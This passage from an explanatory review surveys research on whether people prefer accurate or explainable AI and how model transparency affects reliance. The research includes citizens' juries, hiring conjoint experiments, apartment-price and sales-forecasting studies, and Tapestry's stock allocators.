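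The published test statistics imply that answers had a standard deviation of about 1.4, roughly four times the distance between those averages and the midpoint. Many answers must therefore have favoured the explainable AI.

People leaned further towards accuracy when stakes were high, by 0.42 in the smaller study and 0.28 in the larger. Scarcity had the same effect, by 0.30 and 0.15 respectively. People are therefore most willing to give up understanding under high stakes and scarcity, which is also when they say it matters most.

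These two findings are compatible. Suppose a woman choosing a film would pay 10p for each extra percentage point of accuracy in a recommendation, and £1 for an explanation of it. She would give up at most 10 points of accuracy to get the explanation. For a cancer diagnosis, she would pay £1,000 per point and £5,000 for the explanation. The explanation is worth 5,000 times as much to her, but she would give up at most 5 points for it. Importance ratings reflect how much she values the explanation, while the slider reflects how much accuracy she would give up to get it.

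The effect of stakes on the trade-off may be too small to matter much in practice. In the smaller study, each person saw all four combinations of stakes and scarcity, which draws attention to the differences. In the larger study, each person saw only one combination, and Nussberger and colleagues call the effects extremely small. In an additional experiment, where participants weren't told how far stakes and scarcity could vary, the effect of stakes was still statistically significant but the effect of scarcity was not.

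The general preference for accuracy is better supported, although the study's wording may have exaggerated it. Participants read that a more accurate AI makes fewer mistakes, and Nussberger and colleagues concede that the word "mistakes" may have made accuracy more attractive. One end of the slider also represented an AI with no accuracy at all, which would be useless even if people understood it well. Participants weren't asked to choose between specific options, such as 88% accuracy without reasons and 80% with them, so the clinic can't tell from these results which tool its patients would want.

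### The citizens' juries

Two citizens' juries considered a more concrete choice in February 2019, as van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021), in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, report. A citizens' jury is a group of ordinary people who study a policy question before giving a view on it. One met in Manchester and the other in Coventry, each with 18 members whom the organisers had chosen to resemble the English population. Over five days, the jurors questioned expert witnesses, debated in small groups and voted by secret ballot on which of three systems to use in each of four situations:

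- System A was an expert system, less accurate than a human expert. People could trace its reasoning from start to end.
- System B was a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees. It matched a human expert, and people could know which factors mattered but not how.
- System C was a deep-learning system, more accurate than a human expert. It came with no explanation.

| Situation | System A | System B | System C |
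|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing stroke | 0 (0%) | 5 (14%) | 31 (86%) |
| Matching kidneys for transplant | 1 (3%) | 2 (6%) | 33 (92%) |
| Recruitment | 7 (19%) | 20 (56%) | 9 (25%) |
| Criminal justice | 15 (42%) | 13 (36%) | 8 (22%) |

On recruitment, the Manchester jurors split evenly among the three systems, while 14 of the 18 Coventry jurors chose System B. The two juries voted similarly in the other situations.

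In the medical cases, the jurors thought mainly about saving lives and not wasting kidneys. They saw little need for an AI system to explain a stroke diagnosis, because doctors don't usually explain how they reach one. One juror compared a kidney match to winning the lottery, where people only need to know that they have won. But some worried that doctors would rely too heavily on AI and lose their skills, or that nobody would be held responsible for a fatal mistake.

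In the recruitment case, jurors doubted that there was a single best person for a job, so they valued extra accuracy less. They wanted rejected applicants to learn what to improve. In the criminal justice case, which was about predicting whether someone would reoffend, they thought an explanation could help with rehabilitation and allow a proper conversation about the decision. They also distrusted the data, and one juror wrote that accuracy mattered less because the data were "so subjective anyway". Others thought that an AI might correct the bias of individual officers.

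This pattern may arise because the people affected need to do different things with the decision. A stroke patient and the hospital both want a correct diagnosis, and the patient can't do much with a description of how the system read the scan. A rejected applicant or a suspect may need to dispute the decision with an institution whose interests differ from theirs, which is hard to do without knowing the grounds for it. "Accurate" also means less in those cases, since a system trained on past hiring or policing can reproduce old decisions faithfully and still be unfair. High stakes can't explain the pattern, because System C did worst in criminal justice, where a decision can change the course of a life.

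People may not separate accuracy from fairness as survey questions do. In *People can change, and patterns can be broken*, Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues (2026) questioned 777 Americans about automated decisions on insurance, hiring, prison sentences and mortgages. Participants tended to see unfair or manipulated outcomes as inaccurate. Someone who thinks this way may reject the system labelled most accurate because they don't believe the label.

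The choice of witnesses may also explain why the juries' votes differed between domains. In the medical cases, the witnesses included a patient waiting for a kidney and a support worker from a stroke charity. In the other two, they were recruitment staff and criminal justice experts, who would use such a system rather than be subject to it. Van der Veer and colleagues acknowledge that this may have affected the votes. The organisers also chose accuracy levels that made the choice clear, and real systems may not have those levels.

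### What applicants want besides reasons

If people want explanations so that they can dispute a decision, they should also value other ways to dispute it. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, tested several of these in a conjoint experiment with 1,919 American job seekers. Each person made eight choices between two hiring systems. The systems' features were randomly assigned, so the researchers could estimate how much each feature affected the choice.

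| Change to the hiring system | Effect on the chance of being chosen |
|---|---|
| A human decides after AI suggestions, instead of AI alone | +28.7 points |
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% of qualified applicants | +28.5 points |
| A human reviews the case again after a rejection | +15.6 points |
| Applicants can ask for a human evaluation from the start | +12.9 points |
| Applicants get a meaningful explanation | +12.8 points |
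| An independent body audits the system for bias | +6.8 points |

Wang and colleagues warn that the effects are not exchange rates, so dividing one figure by another does not show that an explanation is worth about nine percentage points of wrongful rejections. Each effect is an average that combines how many people want a feature with how strongly they want it, so it can even be the opposite of what most people prefer.

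People valued an explanation about equally whether the system wrongly rejected 10% or 30% of qualified applicants. This agrees with the nearly flat ratings that Nussberger and colleagues found, and it suggests that applicants want explanations for more than correcting errors. Interviewees in *A cold, technical decision-maker* (2020) said explanations could help detect errors and expose discrimination in hiring, and some also saw them as a mark of respect.

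### Trust when accuracy is unknown

*In AI We Trust?* (Ashoori and Weisz, 2019) found a clear preference for interpretable models. Its 320 participants rated two descriptions of a decision process, one for planning meals and the other for setting a prison sentence. Each description stated whether one could examine the AI model and understand exactly why it had made a decision. On a scale from 1 to 4, processes with an interpretable model scored 2.4 for trustworthiness and those with a black box scored 2.1. This need not contradict the two juries' views on medicine, because participants in this study didn't have to give up accuracy to get an interpretable model.

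Participants also saw no accuracy figure, and some seem to have treated interpretability as a sign of quality. They rated interpretable models higher for reliability (2.8 versus 2.4) and technical competence (2.6 versus 2.2). One wrote of a black box that "the AI could just be picking random items for all anyone knows." Someone who reasons this way has less need for an explanation after learning that the system is right 88% of the time. Promising information about how the model was trained and tested raised trustworthiness ratings from 2.0 to 2.4, slightly more than interpretability did.

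Ashoori and Weisz included two questions about understanding, but dropped the measure because the answers were too inconsistent with each other. Their study therefore doesn't show whether people felt they understood the interpretable models better.

### Loan officers who chose not to look

Participants in the studies above answered questions about imaginary systems. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, Chan (2026) gave participants decisions with real consequences. They acted as loan officers for a private American lender, and their decisions could determine whether real people received $10,000. Chan recruited 2,512 people online, according to *Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough* (Rand, 2026). An AI assessed two borrowers, putting one's risk of default below 10% and the other's above 90%. Participants could follow the AI and fund only the safer borrower, or override it and fund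 both. Many could first choose whether to see why the AI had flagged the riskier borrower.

In Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute*, about 80% of participants chose to see the risk scores when they had the option, but only about 45% chose to see the explanation. Participants who earned a larger bonus if the loans were repaid were more eager than the others to see the scores and more likely to avoid the explanations. In one condition that drew attention to fairness, they skipped the explanation about 10 percentage points more often than people whose pay didn't depend on repayment.

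Participants seem to have avoided the explanation because of what it might contain. Chan's registered plan, *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment* (2025), included a version that replaced the borrowers' race and gender with whether their phone numbers were odd or even. With these arbitrary details, the gap between the two groups almost disappeared. Participants who learned that the AI had penalised non-White or female borrowers were more likely to override it. A loan officer who suspects this and wants the bonus therefore has a reason to avoid the explanation.

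Some participants may have skipped the explanation for another reason. With one loan's risk under 10% and the other's over 90%, there was little doubt about which was safer, so they may have felt that an explanation would add nothing. More of them might have looked at it if the risks had been closer.

A second experiment suggests that people are also poor judges of when an explanation would help. Participants considered a loan that an AI had labelled high risk, perhaps because the borrower had been out of work for two years. They said how much they would pay to learn whether the employment gap was the reason. They were then told that the borrower had spent those years earning a professional certificate. This made the explanation more useful, because if the gap was the reason for the label, they now had grounds to discount it. Yet the amount they would pay fell by 25.6%. It rose, by 23.7%,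 only when Chan led them through the reasoning.

### From stated preferences to use

Chan's participants were in a different position from the jurors. An explanation of a loan decision mostly benefits the borrower, but the loan officer decides whether to open it. Similarly, a survey of the clinic's patients would be weak evidence of whether its doctors would read the network's explanations. Van der Veer and colleagues cite a survey of 170 physicians in which 88% preferred explainable AI, and note that doctors may have to justify a decision to the patient. But nobody asked those physicians to give up any accuracy in exchange for explanations, or observed what they did with the explanations.

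Stated preferences are better evidence about which rules people would accept. Van der Veer and colleagues use the juries' votes to argue against a right to an explanation that applies in every domain, and the juries informed British guidance on explaining AI decisions. The considered views of people who may one day be patients or applicants are what matter for such rules, even if those views don't predict which tool a hospital will buy.

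It is even harder to predict the use of language-model assistants from such answers. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 5,119 American adults in February 2026, and about half said they never use a chatbot. These non-users mostly don't feel they are missing out, so asking them to choose between an accurate assistant and an understandable one would be asking about a product they don't want.

People who use an assistant seldom face the jurors' choice. They usually don't know how often it is right about their kind of question, and it will give reasons for nearly any answer if asked, whether or not those reasons reflect how it produced the answer. They have to judge its accuracy from other signs. Columbia Journalism Review notes that confident wording may sway even people who are wary of chatbots' accuracy, and that chatbots can sound certain when they are wrong and tentative when they are right.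 A user who puts accuracy first may therefore choose the assistant that only sounds more accurate.

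## Whether people follow a simple model more: laboratory experiments

The clinic's network is more accurate than the five-question score, so a doctor has a good reason to follow it more closely whether or not she understands it. To measure how simplicity affects reliance, an experiment therefore has to compare two tools that give the same advice and differ only in what people know about how they work.

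Two research teams have run experiments of this kind. Within each experiment, all participants saw the same cases and recommendations, but they were randomly assigned different descriptions of the model. If the groups' behavior differed by more than chance would produce, the description must be the cause. The method covers only situations in which a simple model is as accurate as a complex one.

### One price model, four presentations

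In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues registered their hypotheses in advance and ran four experiments with 3,800 people from an online marketplace for small jobs. Participants used a model to help them estimate the sale prices of apartments on the Upper West Side of New York. Everyone saw eight facts about each apartment, such as its floor space, maintenance fee and distance from the subway. The researchers varied whether the model used two of these facts or all eight, and whether people saw its formula (a "clear" model) or only its predictions (a "black box").

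The two-feature formula, in dollars, was

$$\text{price} = 350{,}000 \times \text{bathrooms} + 1{,}000 \times \text{square feet} - 260{,}000$$

An apartment with one bathroom and 925 square feet therefore has a predicted price of $1,015,000. Models with two and eight features would normally predict different prices for many apartments. The researchers avoided this by assigning the same values to bathrooms and floor space in both models, and by choosing apartments for which the two predictions matched after rounding to the nearest $100,000.

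In the first experiment, participants practised on ten apartments. For each one they saw the model's prediction, made their own estimate and learned the actual price. They then moved on to twelve new apartments. For each of these they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and gave their own estimate, but did not learn the price.

Ten of the twelve apartments were ordinary. The other two had too many bathrooms for their size, and the formula adds a lot to the price for each bathroom. One was a real one-bedroom, two-bathroom apartment that sold for $649,000, but the two-feature formula priced it at $1.19 million. The researchers invented the other, which had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. Both models priced it at about $1.5 million, which the researchers were confident was far too high.

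### Understanding the model without following it more

Seeing the model's formula helped people guess its predictions only when the formula had two features. People who saw that formula were off by $132,000 on average, while the averages for the other groups ranged from $206,000 to $261,000. The group that saw the eight-feature formula made the worst guesses.

This understanding did not lead people to follow the model more closely on the ordinary apartments. People's final estimates differed from the model's predictions by an average of $155,000 with the clear two-feature model and $151,000 with the eight-feature black box. The published statistics imply a margin of error of very roughly plus or minus $12,000, about 1% of the average price, so the experiment is unlikely to have missed a large effect.

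Participants would have predicted prices more accurately if they had followed the model more. Those with a model missed the actual prices by $232,000 to $248,000, depending on how the model was presented. People without a model missed by $331,000, while the model's own predictions were off by roughly $170,000.

People who saw the simple formula said they were more confident in the model's predictions than people with the eight-feature black box, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but they did not follow those predictions more closely. When Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues repeated the experiment with 750 new people and prices scaled down to typical American levels, the difference in confidence was no longer clear. The results for how well people anticipated the model's predictions and how closely they followed them did not change.

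The third experiment, with 999 people, measured weight on advice, which is how far people moved from their first estimate towards the model's. The planned comparison again showed no clear difference, with a weight of 0.64 for the transparent two-feature model and 0.60 for the eight-feature black box.

That comparison changes both the number of features and whether people can see the formula. An analysis in the paper's appendix separates the two. People gave a model more weight when they could see its formula (p = 0.001), but the number of features made no clear difference. The weight was 0.64 for both clear models, 0.55 for the two-feature black box and 0.60 for the eight-feature one. The main text reports only the planned comparison, so a reader who stops there would conclude that neither factor matters.

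In the first experiment, by contrast, people followed the model slightly less when they could see its formula, ending up about $12,000 further from its predictions on ordinary apartments. The amount of practice may explain the difference. Participants in the first experiment had watched the model price ten apartments and could judge it by its record. Those in the weight-on-advice experiment had no such record, so a visible formula was their only evidence of the model's quality. The researchers did not vary the amount of practice within an experiment, so this explanation is a guess.

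The simple formula had another effect in a small trial run. For each apartment, participants made a first estimate, saw the model and its prediction, and then made a final estimate. People with the clear two-feature model soon began to make first estimates close to the model's, before they had seen its prediction. They had apparently learned how much the model added to the price for a bathroom and a square foot. The researchers then changed the procedure and collected all the first estimates before showing anyone the model, because this learning would have distorted their measure. The learning could benefit an estate agent, though, because someone who has learned a good formula makes better estimates alone, an improvement that weight on advice does not measure.

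### Why people who saw the formula missed the third bathroom

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues expected a visible formula to help people notice that the model overvalued bathrooms. In three of the four experiments, it instead hindered them on the invented three-bathroom apartment. The table gives the effect size in standard deviations, calculated from the published test statistics.

| Experiment | Before giving a final estimate, participants | How much closer a visible formula kept people to the wrong price |
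|---|---|---|
| New York prices | guessed the model's prediction | 0.19 |
| Typical American prices | guessed the model's prediction | 0.34 |
| Weight on advice | had estimated every price before meeting the model | 0.01 (no clear difference) |
| Outliers, no warning | saw the prediction | 0.37 |
| Outliers, with warning | saw the prediction and a warning | 0.00 |

These effects are small to moderate. In the first experiment, people who saw the model's formula stayed about $37,000 closer to a prediction of $1.5 million than people who did not. Showing the formula was meant to help people catch errors, but it made them slightly worse at catching them.

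After the harm did not appear in the weight-on-advice experiment, the researchers proposed two causes for the harm seen in the first two experiments. One is *anchoring*, the tendency of people's estimates to drift towards a number they have just seen. In the first two experiments, people gave their final estimate with their own guess of the model's prediction still on the screen. Those who knew the two-feature formula had guessed high, because they could work out what the model would predict. Those with a black box wrongly assumed that the model would allow for the odd layout, and guessed lower. In the weight-on-advice experiment, the number on the screen was each person's own earlier estimate, which did not depend on the model.

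The other proposed cause is *information overload*. A formula on the screen may distract people from the facts about the apartment, so they may overlook the third bathroom. Participants in the weight-on-advice experiment had studied each apartment before any formula appeared.

The fourth experiment, with 800 people, tested these ideas. Everyone had the two-feature model, and nobody guessed its prediction, so anchoring on a guess can't explain differences between the groups. Half the participants saw a message that flagged the odd apartments as possible outliers. Without the message, people who saw the formula valued the three-bathroom apartment at $1.43 million on average, and people with the black box valued it at $1.32 million. With the message, both groups averaged $1.27 million.

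The result is consistent with information overload but doesn't establish it. The message drew attention to the apartment, but it also gave people a reason to doubt the price. And a formula with only two prices is short. People may have noticed the third bathroom and accepted the high price because the formula seemed to justify it by listing each bathroom at $350,000. The researchers acknowledge that they can't rule this out, because they collected no evidence of what people were thinking, such as spoken commentary.

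The warning also had a less clear effect on another invented apartment, which had three bathrooms in 350 square feet. The gap between people with the formula and people with the black box was about $110,000 without the warning and about $50,000 with it, and the remaining gap may be due to chance.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest warning users about unusual cases, asking them for their own estimate first, and hiding a model's internals until someone asks to see them. They also list reasons to publish a model's formula that are unrelated to whether people follow the model. For example, an outsider can check that a court's model does not use race, and the researchers used their own model's formula to find apartments it would misprice.

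### An average and a neural network with the same forecasts

The apartment model was a linear regression in every condition, and even when it looked short, it did not look trivial. A team at the University of Cologne tested how people respond when they learn that advice comes from something as basic as an average.

Haubitz, Lehmann and colleagues (2021) had built a tool for a large equipment manufacturer to plan its stocks of spare parts. The company decided to show planners how the tool worked, expecting them to follow its advice more closely. This prompted the research in *The Risk of Algorithm Transparency*. The researchers first asked 450 students what they would want in such a situation, and about 95% wanted to know how an algorithm arrived at its advice.

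In a later experiment, 541 students from the same class did a similar task. They chose which parts to carry without exceeding a weight limit, and an algorithm recommended a selection, which was always the best possible one. The algorithm ranked the parts by how likely a repair was to need them relative to their weight, then picked from the top of the list. Students who didn't know the method adopted the recommendation in full about 77% of the time. Explaining the method lowered that by 7.6 percentage points and reduced ratings of the algorithm's competence and reliability.

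In the main experiment, 509 people forecast sales of ten products. For each product they saw a chart of sales in ten past periods and forecast the eleventh. After making all ten forecasts, they saw an algorithm's forecasts and could revise their own. Better forecasts earned a larger bonus.

One group learned only that an algorithm had produced the forecasts. A second group learned that the algorithm averaged sales over the ten past periods. The third learned that it was a neural network, and saw a description of how such a network works and the calculations behind a forecast. Both descriptions were true, because the researchers had trained a network on 100,000 simulated sales histories and it gave the same forecasts for these products as the average did.

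| | No information | "An average" | "A neural network" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rated understanding (1 to 7) | 3.65 | 6.36 | 4.64 |
| Weight on advice | 49.3% | 36.5% | 55.6% |
| Average error of final forecast (units) | 111 | 135 | 107 |

The algorithm alone had an average error of 66 units. People who learned that it simply took an average gave it less weight, by about half a standard deviation, and people who learned that it was a neural network gave it more, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. The group that understood its algorithm best made the worst forecasts, with errors twice as large as the algorithm's. The neural network group had slightly smaller errors than people who knew nothing about the method, but that difference could be due to chance.

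An earlier experiment by the same team, *Keep It Mystic?* (2020), found the same harm. Explaining a simple but optimal forecasting algorithm helped people understand it, but they valued its advice less, used it less and made worse forecasts.

More than half of those who attempted the comprehension questions failed on the first try, and the researchers excluded them, so the 509 participants who remained were unusually careful readers. Less attentive people might have got less from the neural network's description, or skipped it and noticed only the impressive name.

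### Looking too simple for the job

Haubitz and colleagues attribute these results to people's expectations of algorithms. They cite a 2019 survey in which 42% of respondents described an algorithm as a set of mathematical equations, 26% as a step-by-step procedure, and only 14% as a single formula or rule. Someone who expects equations and learns that the algorithm computes an average may be disappointed and conclude that its advice isn't very useful.

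The researchers asked people in the two informed groups to rate the algorithm's complexity relative to what was appropriate for the task, from 1 (much less complex) through 4 (appropriate) to 7 (much more complex). The averaging algorithm scored 3.02 and the neural network 4.55.

They then fitted two straight lines to the relation between this rating and weight on advice, using the data to estimate where one line should end and the other begin. The break fell at 4, the point marked "appropriate". Below it, weight on advice was 15 percentage points lower for each step towards "too simple". Above it, people who found the algorithm needlessly complicated followed it about as much as people who found it suitable, and the line's slight upward slope could be chance.

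Once the analysis accounted for these ratings, the algorithm people had read about no longer made much difference. Even those who had read about the neural network gave it less weight if they thought it was too simple for the task.

In the published version of the paper, Lehmann, Haubitz and colleagues (2022) add a second experiment, which gave participants more information about the task and used a different complex algorithm. They found the same pattern, which they call a plateau curve because use of the advice rises as an algorithm seems less inadequate and then levels off. They conclude that managers need not worry about revealing a complex method, even to people who don't fully understand it, but that revealing one that looks too simple can backfire.

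Participants were randomly assigned a description of the algorithm, so the experiment shows that the description changed behaviour. The evidence that disappointment was the reason is weaker. Participants rated the algorithm's complexity only after they had finished forecasting, so someone who had ignored its advice may have justified that choice by calling it too simple. In a separate analysis, lower expectations of the advice's value accounted for somewhat over a third of the reduction in the weight people gave it after learning about the average, so much of the effect remains unexplained.

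People may also have given the average less weight partly because they had sensible doubts about it. An average of past sales is the best forecast only if sales have no trend or seasonal pattern, as was the case for the simulated products. Someone who thinks she sees sales rising on the chart has a sound reason to doubt an average, which would lag behind the rise, even if she is seeing a pattern in random noise. She can't raise that objection to an algorithm she knows nothing about, and she may assume that a neural network would have spotted the trend.

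If so, forecasters might accept a method that is easy to follow but visibly deals with such patterns. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) recommends decomposing algorithms for transparent forecasts. These algorithms split a sales history into parts such as trend and season. A user can follow each part, and the method does not look like something anyone could do by eye.

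### Why the price formula didn't disappoint people

The two-feature price formula is hardly more complicated than an average, yet seeing it led people to give advice more weight in one experiment, while learning about the average led them to give it less. People may have learned something new from the formula, since few of them could have put a price on a second bathroom in Manhattan. Those who learned about the average had probably already tried to do roughly the same thing by looking at the chart, so they may have thought it would add little to their own forecast. It did add something, because people are less exact at averaging by eye, but they couldn't see that until the end.

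The lack of feedback may matter as much as the content. The Cologne participants learned how accurate the forecasts were only after making all their decisions. People in that position are poor judges of an algorithm's quality. *Beware the performance of an algorithm before relying on it*, by Tse, Hanaki and Mao, reports a stock-price experiment in which people who had no practice stage relied about equally on high-performing and low-performing algorithms. Without feedback, a method's apparent sophistication is one of the few clues to its quality, much as interpretability seemed to serve as a sign of quality for people who had no accuracy figures.

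A model's complexity is an unreliable clue to its quality. The Cologne results give no reason to think that people would have given less weight to a model described as a "neural network" if the network had been bad. Describing models to people could therefore lead them to follow a weak but elaborate model more and a strong but simple one less.

A doctor may see the clinic's five-question score as a summary of thousands of past cases that shows how much each symptom should count, or she may think that she already asks those five questions herself. The experiments suggest that she would follow the score more readily if she saw it as a summary of past cases, but all the participants were students or online workers, and none were treating a patient.

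### When the user knows something the model doesn't

In the Cologne experiments, more reliance was always better because, as Haubitz and colleagues note, the advice was as good as the available data allowed. The fall in weight from 49.3% to 36.5% was therefore underreliance. The same fall could be an improvement in a job where the model is sometimes wrong and the user can tell when. Haubitz and colleagues suggest further research on cases where people and algorithms have different information.

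Suppose a shop uses an average of past sales to forecast sales for ten weeks. In each of the nine ordinary weeks, the average is off by 60 units and the manager's own forecast by 130. In the tenth week, there is a street festival, which the average doesn't account for. The average is off by 300 units that week and the manager's forecast by 100.

| What the manager does | Average error over ten weeks |
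|---|---|
| Follows the average every week | 84 |
| Uses her own forecast every week | 127 |
| Uses her own forecast only in the festival week | 64 |

If she knows the tool is an average, she knows it can't have allowed for the festival, and she can correct the forecast for that week. With an undisclosed algorithm, she has to guess whether its data includes the local calendar, and she might leave a bad forecast alone because she assumes it already accounts for the festival. Participants with the black-box apartment models made a similar mistake when they assumed the model would allow for the odd layouts.

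Disclosure helps in this example only if it makes her more selective about when to follow the tool. If learning that the tool is an average leads her to ignore it altogether, her error rises to 127. The Cologne experiment had no festival for people to react to, so giving the model less weight could only do harm.

Decision researchers use the term *broken leg problem* for cases where a person knows something important that a model leaves out. A model may predict very well who goes to the cinema each week, but anyone who knows that a particular person has a leg in plaster should ignore the model's prediction for that person. The problem is common with simple models because they leave out so much information. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues list real examples, including a tool that classifies heart-attack patients using three yes-or-no questions, although the hospital records sixteen other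 details on arrival and staff can talk to the patient.

Their own experiments partly test whether people use such knowledge. Participants with the two-feature model could see six facts that it ignored, including the number of bedrooms. The visible formula showed that bedrooms didn't affect the model's price, so participants could have worked out why that price would be too high for a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. Yet people who saw the formula corrected the price less than people who didn't, unless a message had pointed to the apartment or they had studied it before seeing the model.

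## Acceptance of simple and opaque algorithms at work

The laboratory participants who gave less weight to an average had no professional experience to rely on instead. Employees who use an algorithm every day know their products, see how their decisions turn out and answer to a manager. The closest workplace counterpart to those experiments is a study of a fashion company whose staff worked with a simple algorithm for some decisions and an opaque one for others.

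### Stocking shops at a fashion company

Allocators at Tapestry, a New York group whose brands include Coach and Kate Spade, decide how many units of each product to send to each shop. A shop that gets too few runs out (a "stockout") and loses sales. *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance* (DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues, 2022) compared how the allocators used two algorithms that recommended these quantities.

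The simple algorithm was a weighted average of the previous three weeks' sales. The opaque one was a machine-learning model that used 16 weeks of data and information about promotions and holidays. Each supplied the recommendations for half of the decisions, according to Brown's article for the MIT Sloan business school, *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms*. Both produced recommendations that conflicted with the allocators' first judgements.

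When allocators felt very uncertain, they accepted more recommendations from the opaque model than from the simple one and made better decisions with it, although the two models performed about equally well. Brown reports that overruling the simple model led to more frequent stockouts, fewer items sold and lower revenue. Because the models performed similarly, these losses probably resulted from the overruling rather than from worse recommendations.

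To find out why, DeStefano and colleagues held 31 interviews with 14 employees: ten decision-makers, two managers and two of the algorithms' developers. They arrived at two explanations.

People engage in **overconfident troubleshooting** when they reject a recommendation because they wrongly believe they understand the processes behind it. Allocators who got a surprising number from the simple model looked for its cause, made up a story connecting the inputs to the output, and often overruled the model because of it.

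Suppose a shop sold 4, 6 and 11 handbags in the last three weeks, and the simple model gives those weeks weights of 20%, 30% and 50%. It recommends sending 8. One allocator, who had expected 12, sees that sales are climbing and that an average will lag behind, so she sends 12. Another, who had expected 6, remembers that a single customer bought five bags last week, so he sends 6. Both have found a real weakness in the calculation, and both have ended up with the number they first expected. If the neural network had recommended 8, neither could have criticized the calculation in this way, because they wouldn't have seen how it reached that number.

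Either allocator might be right about that shop. The worse results of allocators' decisions are the evidence that they were *over*confident, since a plausible story doesn't show that a decision was wrong.

**Social proof** is people's tendency to follow others who may know more when a situation is unclear. The allocators knew that respected colleagues had helped to develop and test the opaque model. They couldn't check the model's reasoning, but they could tell themselves that people with experience like theirs had checked its results.

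### What the Tapestry comparison can separate

Colleagues had worked on only the opaque model, so the comparison can't show how much of its acceptance was due to its opacity rather than their involvement. Separating the two effects would take at least two more versions: a moving average that respected colleagues had tested, and a neural network that they had not worked on. The researchers attribute the result to the combination of opacity and colleagues' involvement.

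Overconfident troubleshooting is harder to separate from opacity because people can only troubleshoot a calculation they can see, so preventing troubleshooting could be one way opacity matters. The interviews support this explanation, but they come from a few people at one company describing their own reasoning.

The neural network was also newer than the moving average. *The Effect of Interpretable Artificial Intelligence on Repeated Managerial Decision-Making under Uncertainty* (Altintas, Seidmann and colleagues, 2024) reports that Tapestry was replacing its moving average with the neural network at the time. Allocators may have been used to correcting the old system, and may have taken the new one as a sign of what management wanted.

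Altintas and colleagues' own experiment avoids most of these complications because everyone who got advice got it from the same algorithm. They recruited college graduates online to run an imaginary bread shop, and analysed results from 609 of them. Each day, participants ordered loaves before they knew how many customers would want. After five days alone, they had 30 days with advice. On each of those days, they chose a quantity, saw the algorithm's, and then kept their own or switched. Higher profits earned them a larger bonus.

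| What participants saw besides the recommendation | Recommendations followed | Trust in AI afterwards (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| General information about AI | 45.2% | 4.09 |
| Why the algorithm recommends what it does | 46.5% | 4.19 |
| How it calculates, step by step | 39.9% | 3.93 |
| Both why and how | 35.7% | 4.33 |
| Its total earnings beside their own | 48.2% | 4.84 |

People who got both explanations followed the algorithm 9.5 percentage points less often than people who got only general information. The step-by-step explanation alone reduced how often people followed it by about 5 points, but this difference could be due to chance. Participants would have earned about 10% more on average by always following the algorithm, and only 52 of the 609 beat it.

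Based on participants' comments, Altintas and colleagues suggest that people who could work through the algorithm's steps came to believe they could calculate a better order themselves. They call this computational overconfidence, and it closely resembles what the Tapestry allocators described. No coworkers had vouched for any algorithm in the bread shop, so a visible procedure can apparently lower acceptance even without social proof.

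Human involvement can also raise acceptance when users see just as much of the algorithm as before. Greiner and colleagues (2025) asked people to estimate Airbnb prices and found that they followed an algorithm more when its description mentioned human expertise. *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*, an overview of 39 papers in *Management Science*, reports that the effect was strongest among people on fixed pay. "Human expertise" is less specific than the involvement of a colleague, but the result makes it likely that both Tapestry explanations are partly right.

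If so, a company could keep its simple model and have respected staff test it. Nobody at Tapestry tried that combination.

### Knowing something the algorithm doesn't

Following the algorithm more was the right policy in the bread shop because participants had no useful information beyond what it used. But an allocator may have information that an algorithm lacks, for example that a shop's street is closed for roadworks. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* (Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong, 2025) studied how people use such information, and its results support showing users at least part of how a model works.

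They suspected that people follow a fixed rule, which they call naïve advice weighting: their weight on advice stays the same from case to case, whether or not they know anything that the algorithm lacks. Suppose a manager gives equal weight to both forecasts for two shops:

| | Algorithm | Manager | Her final forecast | Actual sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop A, where she knows nothing extra | 100 | 140 | 120 | 100 |
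| Shop B, where she knows of a concert next door | 100 | 140 | 120 | 140 |

She misses by 20 in both shops. She should have followed the algorithm in Shop A and her own judgment in Shop B. Changing the weight doesn't help, because the two errors add up to 40 whatever fixed weight she picks.

Balakrishnan and colleagues gave people an algorithm's predictions and had them forecast demand for 20 products. Participants tended to average their own forecasts with the algorithm's by a fixed rule, which raised their errors by 20% to 61%. In a second experiment, the researchers told people which features the algorithm took into account. This cut errors by 25%, even when the algorithm was otherwise a black box. In a third, they discouraged people from averaging and had them use their private knowledge only to decide how far to depart from the algorithm's prediction, which cut errors by 34%.

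*Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* supports the last of these ideas mathematically. It proposes that companies ask people how much to adjust the algorithm's forecast for information that they have and the algorithm doesn't use, instead of asking them for a complete forecast. Under the paper's assumptions, this gives more accurate predictions because people's judgements contain random error. The manager's forecast of 140 for Shop A differed from the algorithm's only because of such error. If she had been asked only for an adjustment, she would probably have said zero for Shop A and about 40 for Shop B.

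Knowing an algorithm's inputs may help where knowing its procedure does not, because the two raise different questions. A manager can tell from a list of inputs whether the algorithm accounts for the concert, as with the street festival earlier. If she sees the whole calculation, she can also ask whether three weeks is too short or whether last week deserves half the weight. She can dispute those choices in every case, even when she has no new information.

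This explanation is an inference, because neither study compared people who saw a list of inputs with people who saw the full calculation. The Tapestry allocators could see that the simple model used only recent sales, so they knew its inputs as well as its procedure, yet they still overruled it, with worse results. Tapestry's staff may also have had less useful private knowledge than the laboratory participants.

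Even with a full list of the algorithm's inputs, a person may count evidence twice when both have used it. Suppose cancer and no cancer are equally likely before a scan. A radiologist sees a shadow on the scan and puts the chance of cancer at 70%, and an AI also estimates 70% from the same shadow. If she treats these as two independent findings, she multiplies the odds (7/3 × 7/3) and arrives at about 84%. But the AI's estimate adds no new evidence, so she should stay at 70%.

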